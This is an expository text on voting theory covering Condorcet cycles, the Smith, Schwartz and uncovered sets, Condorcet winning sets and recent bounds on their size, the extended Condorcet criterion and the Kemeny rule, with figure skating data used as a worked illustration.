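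Survey respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on a left–right scale, and centrist parties were less likely to come last. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the three parties, and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist D66 last. Cycles cannot occur if every voter has single-peaked preferences, and these results suggest that most voters' preferences are close enough to single-peaked to avoid them.

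### Incomplete ballots

Voters who leave candidates unranked can change whether a Condorcet winner exists. Consider these 11 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 2 | b, a, c |

Here a beats both b and c by 6 to 5, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the two voters in the last row list only b, they no longer rank a above c, and c beats a by 5 to 4. a still beats b and b still beats c, so the majorities form a cycle. If the three voters in the second row also list only b, a beats c by 4 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner again.

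Missing rankings can either create a cycle or hide one. If every voter lists only one candidate, a cycle is impossible, because each pairwise comparison compares the two candidates' first-place votes. The plurality winner is then the Condorcet winner, unless there is a tie for the most votes. Records with many short ballots may therefore make cycles look rarer than they would be if every voter ranked all the candidates.

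The surveys have a similar problem, because some people don't rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella put unrated parties last, then repeated the analysis with each missing rating replaced by the party's median rating. The treatment of missing ratings could change the Condorcet winner, but it hardly affected how often cycles occurred.

### Condorcet efficiency

A rule's Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. Condorcet-consistent rules have an efficiency of 100% by definition. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* gives these figures for four other rules, across all its data and for the type of data where each did worst:

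| Rule | All data | Worst type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 94% | 60% (city rankings) |
| Plurality with a runoff | 93% | 59% (city rankings) |
| Plurality | 88% | 46% (city rankings) |
| Borda count | 88% | 77% (Formula 1) |

Instant-runoff voting does better in American political elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) cites earlier research, including a study of 147 elections, that found it very rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's data include 536 American elections that had a Condorcet winner. If Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022 are the only failures among them, instant-runoff voting elected the Condorcet winner in 99.6% of these elections. However, many of them are easy tests because they have a majority favourite, which instant-runoff voting always elects.

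In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the figures for national elections are lower. The Condorcet winner became the largest party in 68% of parliamentary elections under plurality and 61% of those under proportional representation, and it came first in 79% of presidential elections. These figures reflect whole electoral systems, including districts and tactical voting, so they are not directly comparable with those for rules applied to ranked ballots. Under proportional representation, a party can be the Condorcet winner with few first choices, as D66 was in the Netherlands in 2010, when it was the sixth-largest party with 7% of the vote.

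When Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda count to the same surveys, 93.4% of the Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

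## Sets of alternatives that replace a missing Condorcet winner

When every alternative loses to some other, we can still rule some out. In the nine-voter profile where minimax elects the Condorcet loser d, the other three alternatives form a cycle, but each of them defeats d, so it seems reasonable to choose among the three and ignore d.

### The Smith set

A non-empty group of alternatives is dominant if every member defeats every alternative outside the group. The Smith set, which some theorists call the top cycle, is the smallest dominant group. In the nine-voter profile, it consists of a, b and c. The set is named after the mathematician John H. Smith, who wrote about such groups in 1973.

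Every profile has exactly one Smith set. The group of all alternatives is dominant because it has no outsiders to defeat, so at least one dominant group exists. Suppose there were two dominant groups, A and B, with neither inside the other. Then some x in A is not in B, and some y in B is not in A. Since A is dominant, x defeats y, and since B is dominant, y defeats x, which is impossible. So of any two dominant groups, one contains the other. Since there are finitely many alternatives, one dominant group lies inside all the others.

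The Smith set has a single member exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is a dominant group by itself, and no non-empty group can be smaller. Conversely, if the Smith set contains only x, then x defeats every other alternative. The Smith set can have two members only if they tie, because otherwise the one that defeats the other would be the Condorcet winner. So without ties, the Smith set has either one member or at least three.

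An alternative x is in the Smith set exactly when x can reach every other alternative through a chain in which each alternative defeats or ties the next. No chain leads into the Smith set from outside, because every outsider loses to every member. Conversely, if x cannot reach some alternatives, each of those defeats x and everything x can reach, since otherwise x could reach it too. The unreachable alternatives therefore form a dominant group without x, and the Smith set lies inside that group.

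The Smith set can be too large to be useful. In the spatial model with two issues, if no policy is undefeated, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. A series that starts inside a group of policies and ends outside it must at some point replace a member with an outsider that defeats it. So the only dominant group is the whole plane, and the Smith set excludes no policies.

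### The Schwartz set

The Schwartz set, named after the political scientist Thomas Schwartz, treats ties differently. A non-empty group is undefeated if no outsider defeats any of its members, and an undefeated group is minimal if it contains no smaller undefeated group. The Schwartz set consists of the members of all minimal undefeated groups.

Without ties, "no outsider defeats a member" means the same as "every member defeats every outsider", so the two sets are identical. They can differ in a profile like this one, which appeared earlier as an example of a weak Condorcet winner:

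| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |

Here a defeats b by three votes to one, b defeats c by three to one, and a ties with c. The Smith set contains all three alternatives, because a only ties with c, and c loses to b. Nothing defeats a, so a is an undefeated group by itself. Every other undefeated group also contains a, because a group with c must include b, which defeats c, and a group with b must include a, which defeats b. So the Schwartz set contains only a.

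The Schwartz set lies inside the Smith set. Every member of the Smith set defeats every alternative outside it, so an undefeated group with a member outside the Smith set must also include the whole Smith set. Such a group is not minimal, because the Smith set is itself undefeated.

The Schwartz set is more sensible in this profile, since b and c are each clearly defeated by another alternative and a is not. However, this advantage depends on an exact tie. If a fifth voter ranks the alternatives c, a, b, then c defeats a and both sets contain all three alternatives. If the fifth voter's ranking is a, b, c instead, both sets contain only a. Ties are very unlikely in a large electorate, so it hardly matters which set we use there.

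### The Smith criterion

The Smith criterion requires a rule to elect only members of the Smith set. Electowiki's *Condorcet method* reports that many advocates of Condorcet-consistent rules want them to satisfy this criterion too.

The Smith criterion, which requires a rule to elect a member of the Smith set, implies both the Condorcet winner criterion and the Condorcet loser criterion. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set, so the rule must elect it. If there is a Condorcet loser, all the other alternatives form a dominant group, because each of them defeats the loser. The Smith set lies inside this group, so the rule can't elect the loser.

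The converse is false. Black's rule, which elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner, satisfies both the winner and the loser criteria. To see that it violates the Smith criterion, we can add a fifth alternative, e, to the nine-voter profile, immediately below d on every ballot:

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | over e | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
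| b | 3 | – | 6 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| c | 6 | 3 | – | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 9 | 21 |
| e | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – | 12 |

The Smith set is still a, b and c, but Black's rule elects d. This is hard to defend, because d wins only when e is also a candidate, and every voter ranks e below d. If e withdraws, d has 12 points and each of the others has 14. The example needs five alternatives because, with four and no ties, the alternative outside a three-member Smith set is the Condorcet loser, which Black's rule never elects.

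One remedy is to remove everyone outside the Smith set before counting Borda points. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, achieves something similar without identifying the Smith set first. If we compute Borda scores from margins, the average is zero. When we add up the scores of the Smith set's members, the margins between them cancel, leaving only their positive margins over outsiders. So while any outsiders remain, at least one member has an above-average score and survives. Some other candidate must then be below average, so the elimination continues until all the outsiders are gone.

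Copeland's rule, which scores each alternative by its pairwise wins minus its losses, also satisfies the Smith criterion, because every member of the Smith set outscores every alternative outside it. Suppose there are m alternatives and s of them are in the Smith set. A member has at least m − s wins and at most s − 1 losses, so its score is at least m − 2s + 1. An alternative outside the set has at least s losses and at most m − s − 1 wins, so its score is at most m − 2s − 1. Minimax violates the criterion, since it can elect a Condorcet loser.

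### Choosing within a three-way cycle

The Smith criterion rules out no one when all the candidates form a single cycle. Condorcet proposed a method for this case, which *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) describes as unambiguous for three candidates but vague for more. With three candidates, it keeps the two largest majorities and drops the smallest, which gives the same result as minimax, ranked pairs, the Kemeny rule and several other modern rules.

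Black's rule and Condorcet's proposal can elect different candidates. In the cycle from Oakland's 2022 school board election, the smallest majority was Manigo's over Hutchinson, so Condorcet's proposal drops that majority and elects Hutchinson. The Borda scores, calculated from margins, are −511 for Manigo, 253 for Hutchinson and 258 for Resnick, so Black's rule elects Resnick. All three candidates are in the Smith set, so both results satisfy the Smith criterion.

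### The uncovered set

A more serious problem is that the Smith set can contain an alternative that every voter ranks below some other alternative. Consider three voters and four alternatives:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | c, d, a, b |
| 3 | d, a, b, c |

All three voters prefer a to b. But b defeats c, c defeats d and d defeats a, each by two votes to one, so the four alternatives form a cycle and the Smith set contains all of them, including b.

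So a rule can satisfy the Smith criterion and still elect b. Llull's procedure of 1299 compares two candidates and then matches the winner against the next. When there are no ties, it always elects a member of the Smith set, because once a member enters the contest, only another member can defeat it. But if a faces d first, and the winners then face c and b in that order, d beats a, c beats d, and b beats c. The procedure elects b even though everyone prefers a to b.

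The usual remedy is the uncovered set, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980. When there are no ties, an alternative x covers y if x defeats y and everything that y defeats. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. In the example, a covers b because a defeats b and c, and b defeats only c. Nothing covers a, c or d, so these three form the uncovered set.

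If every voter prefers x to y, then x covers y. Any voter who prefers y to a third alternative z also prefers x to z, so x defeats everything that y defeats. This is why the example needs four alternatives. For b to be in the Smith set, some chain must lead from b back to a. But a defeats everything that b defeats, so the chain needs at least two alternatives between b and a.

The uncovered set is never empty. If x covers y, then x has at least one more win than y, so nothing can cover an alternative with the most wins. Copeland's rule therefore elects an uncovered alternative. The uncovered set also lies inside the Smith set. Every member of the Smith set defeats every outsider, and outsiders can defeat only other outsiders, so every member covers every outsider.

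A member of the Smith set may need a long chain of defeats to reach some of its rivals, but an uncovered alternative can reach every rival in at most two steps. If y defeats x but does not cover it, then x defeats some z that y does not defeat, so z defeats y and x reaches y in two steps. In the example, b needs three steps to reach a, so it is covered.

The uncovered set doesn't always narrow the choice. In a three-way cycle, it contains all three alternatives. The set also has several versions, because when there are ties, theorists have to decide whether x must match y's ties as well as y's wins to cover y.

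### Condorcet winning sets

In 2011, Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine looked for a committee that could win collectively, rather than a group of candidates that should contain the winner. A committee is a Condorcet winning set if, for every candidate outside it, a majority of voters prefer at least one committee member to that candidate. Different voters may prefer different members. Equivalently, fewer than half of the voters prefer the outside candidate to every committee member, though some definitions also allow exactly half.

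In the original three-voter cycle, any two alternatives form a Condorcet winning set, because only one voter ranks the third alternative first. A Condorcet winner forms a Condorcet winning set by itself.

A Condorcet winning set need not overlap with the Smith set. In Borda's profile, c is the Condorcet winner and a is the Condorcet loser, but a and b together form a Condorcet winning set because only 6 of the 21 voters rank c first. Condorcet winning sets therefore make more sense for choosing a committee or a shortlist than for choosing a single winner. Even for a committee, the condition is quite weak, because adding any alternative to a Condorcet winning set produces another one.

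If there are no ties, a committee of at most log₂(m + 1) members is always enough for m alternatives. On average, an alternative defeats half of its rivals, so some alternative defeats at least half. We can build the committee by adding that alternative, removing it and everything it defeats from consideration, and repeating with the rest. Each step removes more than half of the remaining alternatives, so with 1,000 alternatives the committee has at most nine members.

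Every outsider loses to a single member of this committee, which is more than the definition requires. Lin and colleagues show that no fixed committee size can guarantee this property. For every size k, there are profiles in which every committee of that size faces an outsider that defeats each member separately. With three members, the outsider can win almost two-thirds of the vote against each. A Condorcet winning set may still exist in such profiles, because different voters may prefer different members to the outsider.

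A set of two alternatives is not always enough, as in the following example. There are 15 voters and 15 alternatives, divided into blocks A, B and C of five alternatives each. Five voters rank the blocks in the order A, B, C, five in the order B, C, A, and five in the order C, A, B. Within every block, the five voters in each of these groups rank the alternatives 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234, respectively.

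If a committee consists of a₁ and any member of B, 8 of the 15 voters prefer a₅ to both members, because ten voters rank block A above block B and eight of those ten rank a₅ above a₁. If both members come from A, the ten voters who rank C above A prefer everything in C to both of them. The other cases are similar. With longer blocks, the share of voters who prefer the alternative outside the committee approaches two-thirds.

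For each k, there are profiles in which, for every committee of k members, almost 2/(k + 1) of the voters prefer some alternative outside the committee to all its members. For k = 3 this fraction is almost half, just too small to rule out a Condorcet winning set of three.

### Six members, then five

Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that a Condorcet winning set with at most six members always exists, however many voters and alternatives there are. The best previous fixed bound was 32, which followed from 2020 work on a related problem.

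The proof builds on a stable lottery. In a two-player game, one player chooses a committee of k members and the other chooses a challenger, whose score is the share of voters who prefer it to every committee member. If the second player draws the challenger at random, the first can draw k members independently from the same distribution. For each voter, the challenger is then one of k + 1 equivalent draws, so the voter ranks it first with probability at most 1/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, a single lottery over committees therefore keeps every challenger's average score at or below 1/(k + 1).

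For k = 6 that is one-seventh, far below half. But this is an average over the lottery's committees, and each committee might lose to a different challenger, while a Condorcet winning set must not lose to any. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues therefore construct a distribution over committees that does well against any candidate, even among any small subset of the voters, and show that at least one of these committees must succeed against every challenger. Their argument guarantees a committee of k members for which no outsider has the support of a share α of the voters, if α/(1 − ln α) is at least 2/(k + 1). At α = 1/2 the left side is about 0.295, so the condition holds for six members, where the right side is about 0.286, but not for five, where it is about 0.333.

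*A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced the number to five, the best general bound known. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, which uses a probability distribution D over the alternatives. For each voter, the alternatives fill the line from 0 to 1 in order from worst to best, each taking up a block as wide as its probability in D. An alternative's rank for that voter is the point where its block starts, which is the probability that the voter prefers it to a random draw from D.

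Let t be a threshold between 0 and 1. The blocks that start above t have a total width of at most 1 − t, so a random draw from D ranks above t for, on average, at most a share 1 − t of the voters. The proof uses a D that contains only the alternatives that rank above t for the most voters. The average over D then equals the maximum over all alternatives, so every alternative ranks above t for at most a share 1 − t of the voters. Changing D also changes the ranks, so it isn't obvious that such a D exists. Song, Nguyen and Lin obtained one from a model of a market, and Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem directly.

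Suppose we draw k committee members at random from D. For each voter, this is like choosing k random points on the line. If at least one point is above t, then anything the voter prefers to the whole committee must start above t. The probability that no point is above t is t^k, so there is some committee for which this happens for at most a share t^k of the voters.

A voter who prefers an outsider to this whole committee must either be one of those voters or rank the outsider above t. So the outsider's support is at most

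1 − t + t^k.

With five members, the best choice of t is about 0.67, which brings this down to 46.5%, less than half. With four members, it can't go below 52.8%, so the argument doesn't work.

### Are three members always enough?

Lin and colleagues credit Elkind, Lang and Saffidine with the conjecture that a Condorcet winning set of three always exists. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjectured more generally that 2/(k + 1) is the correct bound for every committee size k. As of October 2026, both conjectures were open, and nobody knew whether even four members are always enough. Epoch AI's collection of open problems for AI systems includes *Condorcet Winning Sets*, the unsolved problem of finding an election in which no committee of three is a Condorcet winning set.

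*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) proves by computer that any such election must have at least nine alternatives. The paper's program assigns a share of the electorate to every possible ranking and a challenger to every possible committee, then looks for the assignment that makes the weakest challenger as strong as possible. Because the program uses shares instead of individual voters, the result holds for electorates of any size. Earlier searches had to fix the number of voters, and the largest covered only 12.

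The number of rankings still grows very quickly with the number of alternatives, reaching 40,320 for eight. When the committee has three members, the program can ignore the order of the last three places, which leaves 6,720 cases. Zilberstein and colleagues also confirmed the general conjecture for all elections with fewer than nine alternatives, and for larger ones if the committee includes at least eight-ninths of the alternatives.

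Better bounds are known when voters' preferences have a spatial structure. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) proves that four members are enough for a Condorcet-winning set if voters and candidates are points on a plane and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them by straight-line distance.

Smaller committees are also enough for most random profiles. Under impartial culture, each voter has a one-third chance of preferring a given outsider to both members of a committee of two. In a large electorate with a fixed number of alternatives, almost any two alternatives therefore form a Condorcet winning set. Committees do slightly worse when the alternatives far outnumber the voters. Lin and colleagues found that only about two-thirds of the voters can then be expected to prefer some member of the best committee of three to the committee's strongest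 challenger, compared with three-quarters in the large electorate.

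## The extended Condorcet criterion for full rankings

Choosing a winner or a committee does not rank the remaining alternatives, but some decisions need a complete ranking. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, notes that few real decisions need one, with sport a notable exception. In figure skating, the judges' rankings must be combined to give every skater a place.

When the pairwise majorities form a cycle, no ranking can meet the natural requirement that x be above y whenever x defeats y. If a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a, the ranking would have to place a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c, even though c defeats a. The rankings abc, bca and cab each contradict one of the three majorities, and the other three rankings each contradict two.

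A ranking that agrees with all the pairwise defeats exists unless some of the defeats form a cycle. If there is no cycle, at least one alternative is undefeated. We can put it first, remove it, and repeat with the rest, so that no alternative loses to one ranked below it. Ties do not prevent this, but they may allow several such rankings.

### Two weaker demands

Since pairwise majorities can form cycles, a rule that must handle every profile can only satisfy a weaker condition. One option, proposed by Young and Levenglick, is to require that a Condorcet winner come first and a Condorcet loser come last. Requiring the loser to come last is stronger than the Condorcet loser criterion, which only keeps the loser out of first place. The Borda count satisfies the loser criterion, but when Condorcet's 81 voters reverse their ballots, it ranks the Condorcet loser second out of three.

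Another criterion requires a voting rule to agree with every pairwise majority whenever the majorities form a linear order, with no ties or cycles. For Borda's 21 voters, the rule would have to rank c first, b second and a third. Truchon calls this "Condorcet consistency", although most writers use that name for the requirement to elect the Condorcet winner.

Neither demand implies the other. Suppose that a defeats all the others, d loses to all the others, and b defeats c. Only the second demand requires b to be ranked above c. Now suppose instead that b, c and d form a cycle, and that there is also a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser. The majorities don't form a linear order, so only the first demand applies.

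Even together, the two demands can miss something obvious:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 2 | b, c, a, e, f, d |
| 3 | c, a, b, f, d, e |

In some elections, every voter ranks a, b and c above d, e and f, but majority preferences form a cycle within each group of three. There is then no Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser, and the majority relation is not a linear order. A rule could therefore satisfy criteria that apply only when one of these exists and still rank d first.

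### Condorcet partitions

Truchon (1998), in *An Extension of the Condorcet Criterion and Kemeny Orders*, proposed a criterion for full rankings. If a majority ranks s ahead of t, and no majority cycle includes both, then s must be ahead of t in the final ranking.

The formal definition uses blocks. Divide the alternatives into ordered blocks X₁, X₂, …, Xₚ, so that each alternative is in exactly one block. This is a Condorcet partition if

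N(s, t) > N(t, s) whenever s is in an earlier block than t.

The extended Condorcet criterion requires the final ranking to keep the blocks of every Condorcet partition in order. If a rule returns several rankings, each one must do this. Truchon's summary mentions an absolute majority, but the formal definition in his 2004 paper only compares how many voters prefer each alternative to the other, so a simple majority is enough.

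In the six-alternative example, {a, b, c} followed by {d, e, f} is a Condorcet partition. The criterion therefore requires a, b and c to take the first three places, in any order. A single block containing all the alternatives is also a Condorcet partition, but it imposes no requirement.

The extended criterion implies that a Condorcet winner must be ranked first and a Condorcet loser last, because the winner can form the first block by itself and the loser can form the last. If the majorities form a linear order, every alternative can have its own block. The criterion also implies the Smith criterion, because the Smith set and the remaining alternatives form a Condorcet partition with two blocks.

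Some writers define the criterion with only two blocks. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, require the ranking to place the first block above the second if a majority prefers x to y for every x in the first and every y in the second. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, call this two-block version the Condorcet criterion and present the version with many blocks as a generalisation.

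The two versions are equivalent. A partition with two blocks is a special case of one with many, so the many-block version implies the two-block version. Conversely, if s is in an earlier block than t in some Condorcet partition, we can cut the partition immediately after the block containing s. Everything before the cut defeats everything after it, so the two sides form a Condorcet partition with two blocks. The two-block version then requires s to be above t.

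The alternatives before a cut form a dominant group, meaning that each defeats every alternative outside the group. So the extended criterion requires the ranking to place every dominant group above all other alternatives.

### The finest partition

A profile can have several Condorcet partitions, because merging two consecutive blocks produces another one. But exactly one partition has the most blocks, and every other partition comes from merging some of its consecutive blocks.

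The proof uses the fact that, of any two dominant groups, one contains the other. We can therefore list all the dominant groups as D₁, D₂, …, Dₚ, where each lies inside the next and the last contains every alternative. The first block is D₁, the second consists of the members of D₂ that are not in D₁, and so on. If s is in block i and t is in a later block, then s belongs to Dᵢ and t does not, so s defeats t. The blocks therefore form a Condorcet partition.

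No Condorcet partition can split these blocks further. In any Condorcet partition, the first block is a dominant group, and so are the first two blocks together, the first three, and so on. All these groups are on the list, so every cut in the partition is also a cut in ours. Truchon notes that Laslier proved uniqueness in 1997 for majority relations without ties. Phung and Hamel prove a more general version that also lets us fix the order of some pairs in advance.

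The first block of the finest partition is the Smith set. If we remove it, the Smith set of the remaining alternatives is the second block, and we can find the rest in the same way.

Two alternatives are in the same block exactly when each can reach the other through a chain in which every alternative defeats or ties the next. Together, the two chains form a cycle.

The proof is the same as for the Smith set. No chain leads into a dominant group from outside, so if x is in an earlier block than y, then y cannot reach x. Conversely, if y cannot reach x, the alternatives that y cannot reach form a dominant group that contains x but not y, so x and y are in different blocks.

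*Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) describes the same blocks using a majority graph that has two opposite arrows for each tie. The blocks are then the graph's strongly connected components, the largest groups in which we can follow arrows from any member to any other.

Here is an example with three voters:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
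|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | a, c, d, b, e |
| 3 | a, d, b, c, e |

The pairwise counts are:

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | over e | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 0 | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Alternative a defeats all the others, and e loses to all the others. Among the remaining three, b defeats c, c defeats d and d defeats b. The finest partition is {a}, {b, c, d}, {e}, so the extended criterion requires a to be first and e last but allows any order of b, c and d. This leaves 6 of the 120 possible rankings.

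We can also find the blocks by counting wins. Phung and Hamel show that members of earlier blocks always have more wins than members of later ones, so if a dominant group of k alternatives exists, it consists of the k with the most wins. To test whether these k form a dominant group, we add up their wins, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Their comparisons with one another always contribute k(k − 1)/2. With m alternatives in total, their comparisons with the others contribute at most k(m − k), and only if the k alternatives defeat all the others. So they form a dominant group exactly when their wins add up to k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k).

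In the example, the totals for the top one, two, three and four alternatives are 4, 6, 8 and 10. A dominant group requires totals of 4, 7, 9 and 10 at those sizes, so the cuts come after the first and fourth alternatives.

### Majorities inside a block

In this example b defeats c, yet the extended criterion allows a ranking with c above b. No ranking can agree with all three majorities in the cycle. The order b, c, d contradicts only the majority for d over b. The order c, d, b contradicts only the one for b over c, and the order d, b, c contradicts only the one for c over d. All three majorities are two votes to one, so their sizes give no reason to prefer one of these orders.

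The same is true of any defeat inside a block. If x defeats y in the same block, some chain of defeats or ties leads from y back to x. If we rank the alternatives in the order of this chain, from y at the top to x at the bottom, the only defeat in the cycle we contradict is x's defeat of y.

However, giving up that defeat may contradict other majorities outside the cycle. In the earlier example of three voters with the rankings abcd, cdab and dabc, the majorities put all four alternatives in one block. The ranking d, a, b, c contradicts only one majority, the two-to-one majority for c over d. The ranking b, c, d, a contradicts three, including the unanimous preference for a over b. The extended criterion allows all 24 possible rankings here, so a ranking can satisfy it and still contradict a unanimous preference.

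Ties can also keep alternatives in the same block. If voter 2 leaves the five-alternative example, both remaining voters rank b above c, while d ties with b and with c. The majority graph is then the same as in an example in Kawashima and Sukegawa. The blocks are still {a}, {b, c, d} and {e}, so the extended criterion does not require b to be above c, even though no cycle of defeats remains. They also discuss a stronger criterion that does require this.

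Whether the ranking must follow a majority also depends on which other alternatives are available. If d withdraws from the original five-alternative example, b and c are no longer in a cycle, and the criterion requires b to be above c. A new alternative can therefore remove a requirement, but it cannot create one between two existing alternatives. If x must be above y in the larger set, some dominant group contains x but not y, and the rest of that group is still dominant when the new alternative is taken away.

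### Neighbours in the ranking

Young and Levenglick use a stronger condition, which also restricts the order within blocks. In a ranking the rule returns, no alternative may defeat the one directly above it. If two alternatives in consecutive places tie, the rule must also return the ranking with the two swapped.

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking doesn't change the order of any other pair. So if the lower one defeats the upper one, the swap brings the ranking closer to the voters' preferences without contradicting any other majority. This argument doesn't work for alternatives that are further apart, because swapping them also changes their order relative to everything in between.

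At least one ranking always satisfies the condition on defeats. We can find one by starting with any ranking and swapping two neighbours whenever the lower one defeats the upper one. Each swap reduces the number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings, so the process must stop.

The neighbour condition implies the extended criterion. Suppose a ranking violates the extended criterion by placing t above s, although s belongs to a dominant group and t does not. As we move down the ranking from t to s, we go from outside the group to inside it, so at some point an outsider is directly above a member. But the member defeats the outsider, so the ranking also violates the neighbour condition. Dwork and colleagues give a similar proof, in which they choose s and t as close together as possible.

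The converse is false. In the five-alternative example, the ranking a, b, d, c, e satisfies the extended criterion but violates the neighbour condition, because d defeats b. Only the three voters' own rankings satisfy the neighbour condition.

The table shows how many rankings each demand allows in the two examples:

| Demand | Five alternatives, one cycle | Six alternatives, two cycles |
|---|---|---|
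| Agree with every majority | 0 of 120 | 0 of 720 |
| Condorcet winner first, Condorcet loser last | 6 | 720 |
| Follow the majorities if they form a linear order | 120 | 720 |
| Extended Condorcet criterion | 6 | 36 |
| Neighbour condition | 3 | 9 |

The neighbour condition still allows some poor rankings. If three voters rank the alternatives abcd, cdab and dabc, the ranking bcda satisfies the condition, because each alternative defeats the next. But it puts b first and a last, although every voter prefers a to b. The condition doesn't rule this out because a and b are not neighbours in the ranking.

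### Cycles in Olympic figure skating

Figure skating shows how much of a real ranking the extended criterion can determine. Under the rules that Truchon studied, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters. The International Skating Union then combined these rankings, so each judge was in effect a voter. Truchon's *Figure Skating and the Theory of Social Choice* compares several ways to combine the rankings for 24 Olympic competitions. His 2004 study covers 30 competitions: the men's, women's and pairs' short and free programmes at the Games of 1976, 1988, 1992, 1994 and 2002.

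Truchon found cycles in 12 of the 30 competitions. He had expected few, because the judges assess the same performances and should largely agree. He lists 19 cycles, the longest with nine skaters. One cycle, in the men's free programme of 1992, lies inside another, so the list contains 18 separate groups of skaters.

Only seven of these 19 cycles, in six competitions, consist entirely of defeats. The others include ties, which can occur even with an odd number of judges because a judge may rank two skaters as equals. A cycle with a tie still puts its skaters in the same block, but a ranking may be able to agree with every defeat. In the men's free programme of 1976, for example, skater 7 defeated skater 6, skater 6 defeated skater 8, and skaters 7 and 8 tied. The order 7, 6, 8 agrees with both defeats.

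Most of the cycles involved skaters in the middle of the ranking. Every competition had a Condorcet winner except the women's free programmes of 1992 and 1994, where two skaters tied for first. This fits the evidence that public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. A full ranking gives cycles many more chances to occur, since a competition with 27 skaters contains 2,925 groups of three. Skaters in the middle may also be closer in quality than those at the top, which would make their pairwise results less predictable.

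Cycles occurred in 9 of 15 short programmes, compared with 3 of 15 free programmes. Truchon finds this paradoxical, because the short programme is supposed to be the most objective part of the competition.

The women's short programme of 2002 had 27 skaters, whom Truchon identifies by letters. The finest Condorcet partition has 20 blocks, and only two of them contain more than one skater:

| Places | Skaters | Order under the extended criterion |
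|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A, B, C, D, E | Fixed |
| 6–11 | F, G, H, I, J, K | Open |
| 12–19 | L, M, N, O, P, Q, R, S | Fixed |
| 20–22 | T, U, V | Open |
| 23–27 | W, X, Y, Z, ZZ | Fixed |

Each of the other 18 skaters forms a block alone, so each has a fixed place. For example, 11 skaters are in earlier blocks than L, so L must be 12th. The criterion determines the order of all but 18 of the 351 pairs of skaters. Of those 18 pairs, 15 are in the larger open block and three are in the smaller one.

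These 18 pairs still leave 4,320 possible rankings, because there are 720 ways to order the six skaters and six ways to order the three. By Truchon's count, the neighbour condition allows only 31 orders of the six, and it always allows three orders of a cycle of three.

The extended criterion allows any of the six skaters from F to K to be sixth or eleventh in the short programme, and the difference could matter to them. The final result combined each skater's places in the short and free programmes, with the free programme counting double. Truchon notes that entry to future competitions may depend on finishing in about the top ten.

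## Which ranking rules satisfy the extended criterion

The extended criterion did not determine the order of nine skaters in 2002, but a complete rule must rank every skater. To satisfy the criterion, it must also rank every member of a dominant group above every outsider.

### The Kemeny rule

A ranking disagrees with a voter about a pair if it puts the two alternatives in the opposite order. The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, adds up the disagreements over all pairs and all voters, and returns the ranking with the smallest total. If x is above y in the ranking, the voters who disagree about this pair are those who prefer y to x. So

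total disagreement = the sum of N(y, x) over every pair with x above y.

In Borda's profile of 21 voters, every majority is 13 to 8. The order c, b, a follows all three majorities, so 8 voters disagree with it on each pair, for a total of 24 disagreements. The plurality order a, b, c contradicts all three majorities, so its total is 13 + 13 + 13 = 39.

The Kemeny rule minimizes the total margin of the majorities it contradicts, so in a three-way cycle it contradicts only the majority with the smallest margin. In the cycle from Oakland's 2022 school board election, that majority was Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson, so the Kemeny ranking is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo.

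Several rankings can tie for the smallest total number of disagreements. When three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, each of these rankings has a total of four disagreements with the voters, and each of the other three possible rankings has five. The rule then returns abc, bca and cab.

No alternative in a Kemeny ranking defeats the one directly above it, because otherwise swapping the two would reduce the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. This is the neighbour condition, which implies the extended criterion, so the Kemeny rule satisfies both.

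Two neighbours in a Kemeny ranking may also tie, so Truchon's 2004 proof is not quite right. He follows the ranking down from one alternative to another and writes every step as a strict defeat. His conclusion still holds, because an outsider can neither defeat nor tie with a member of a dominant group.

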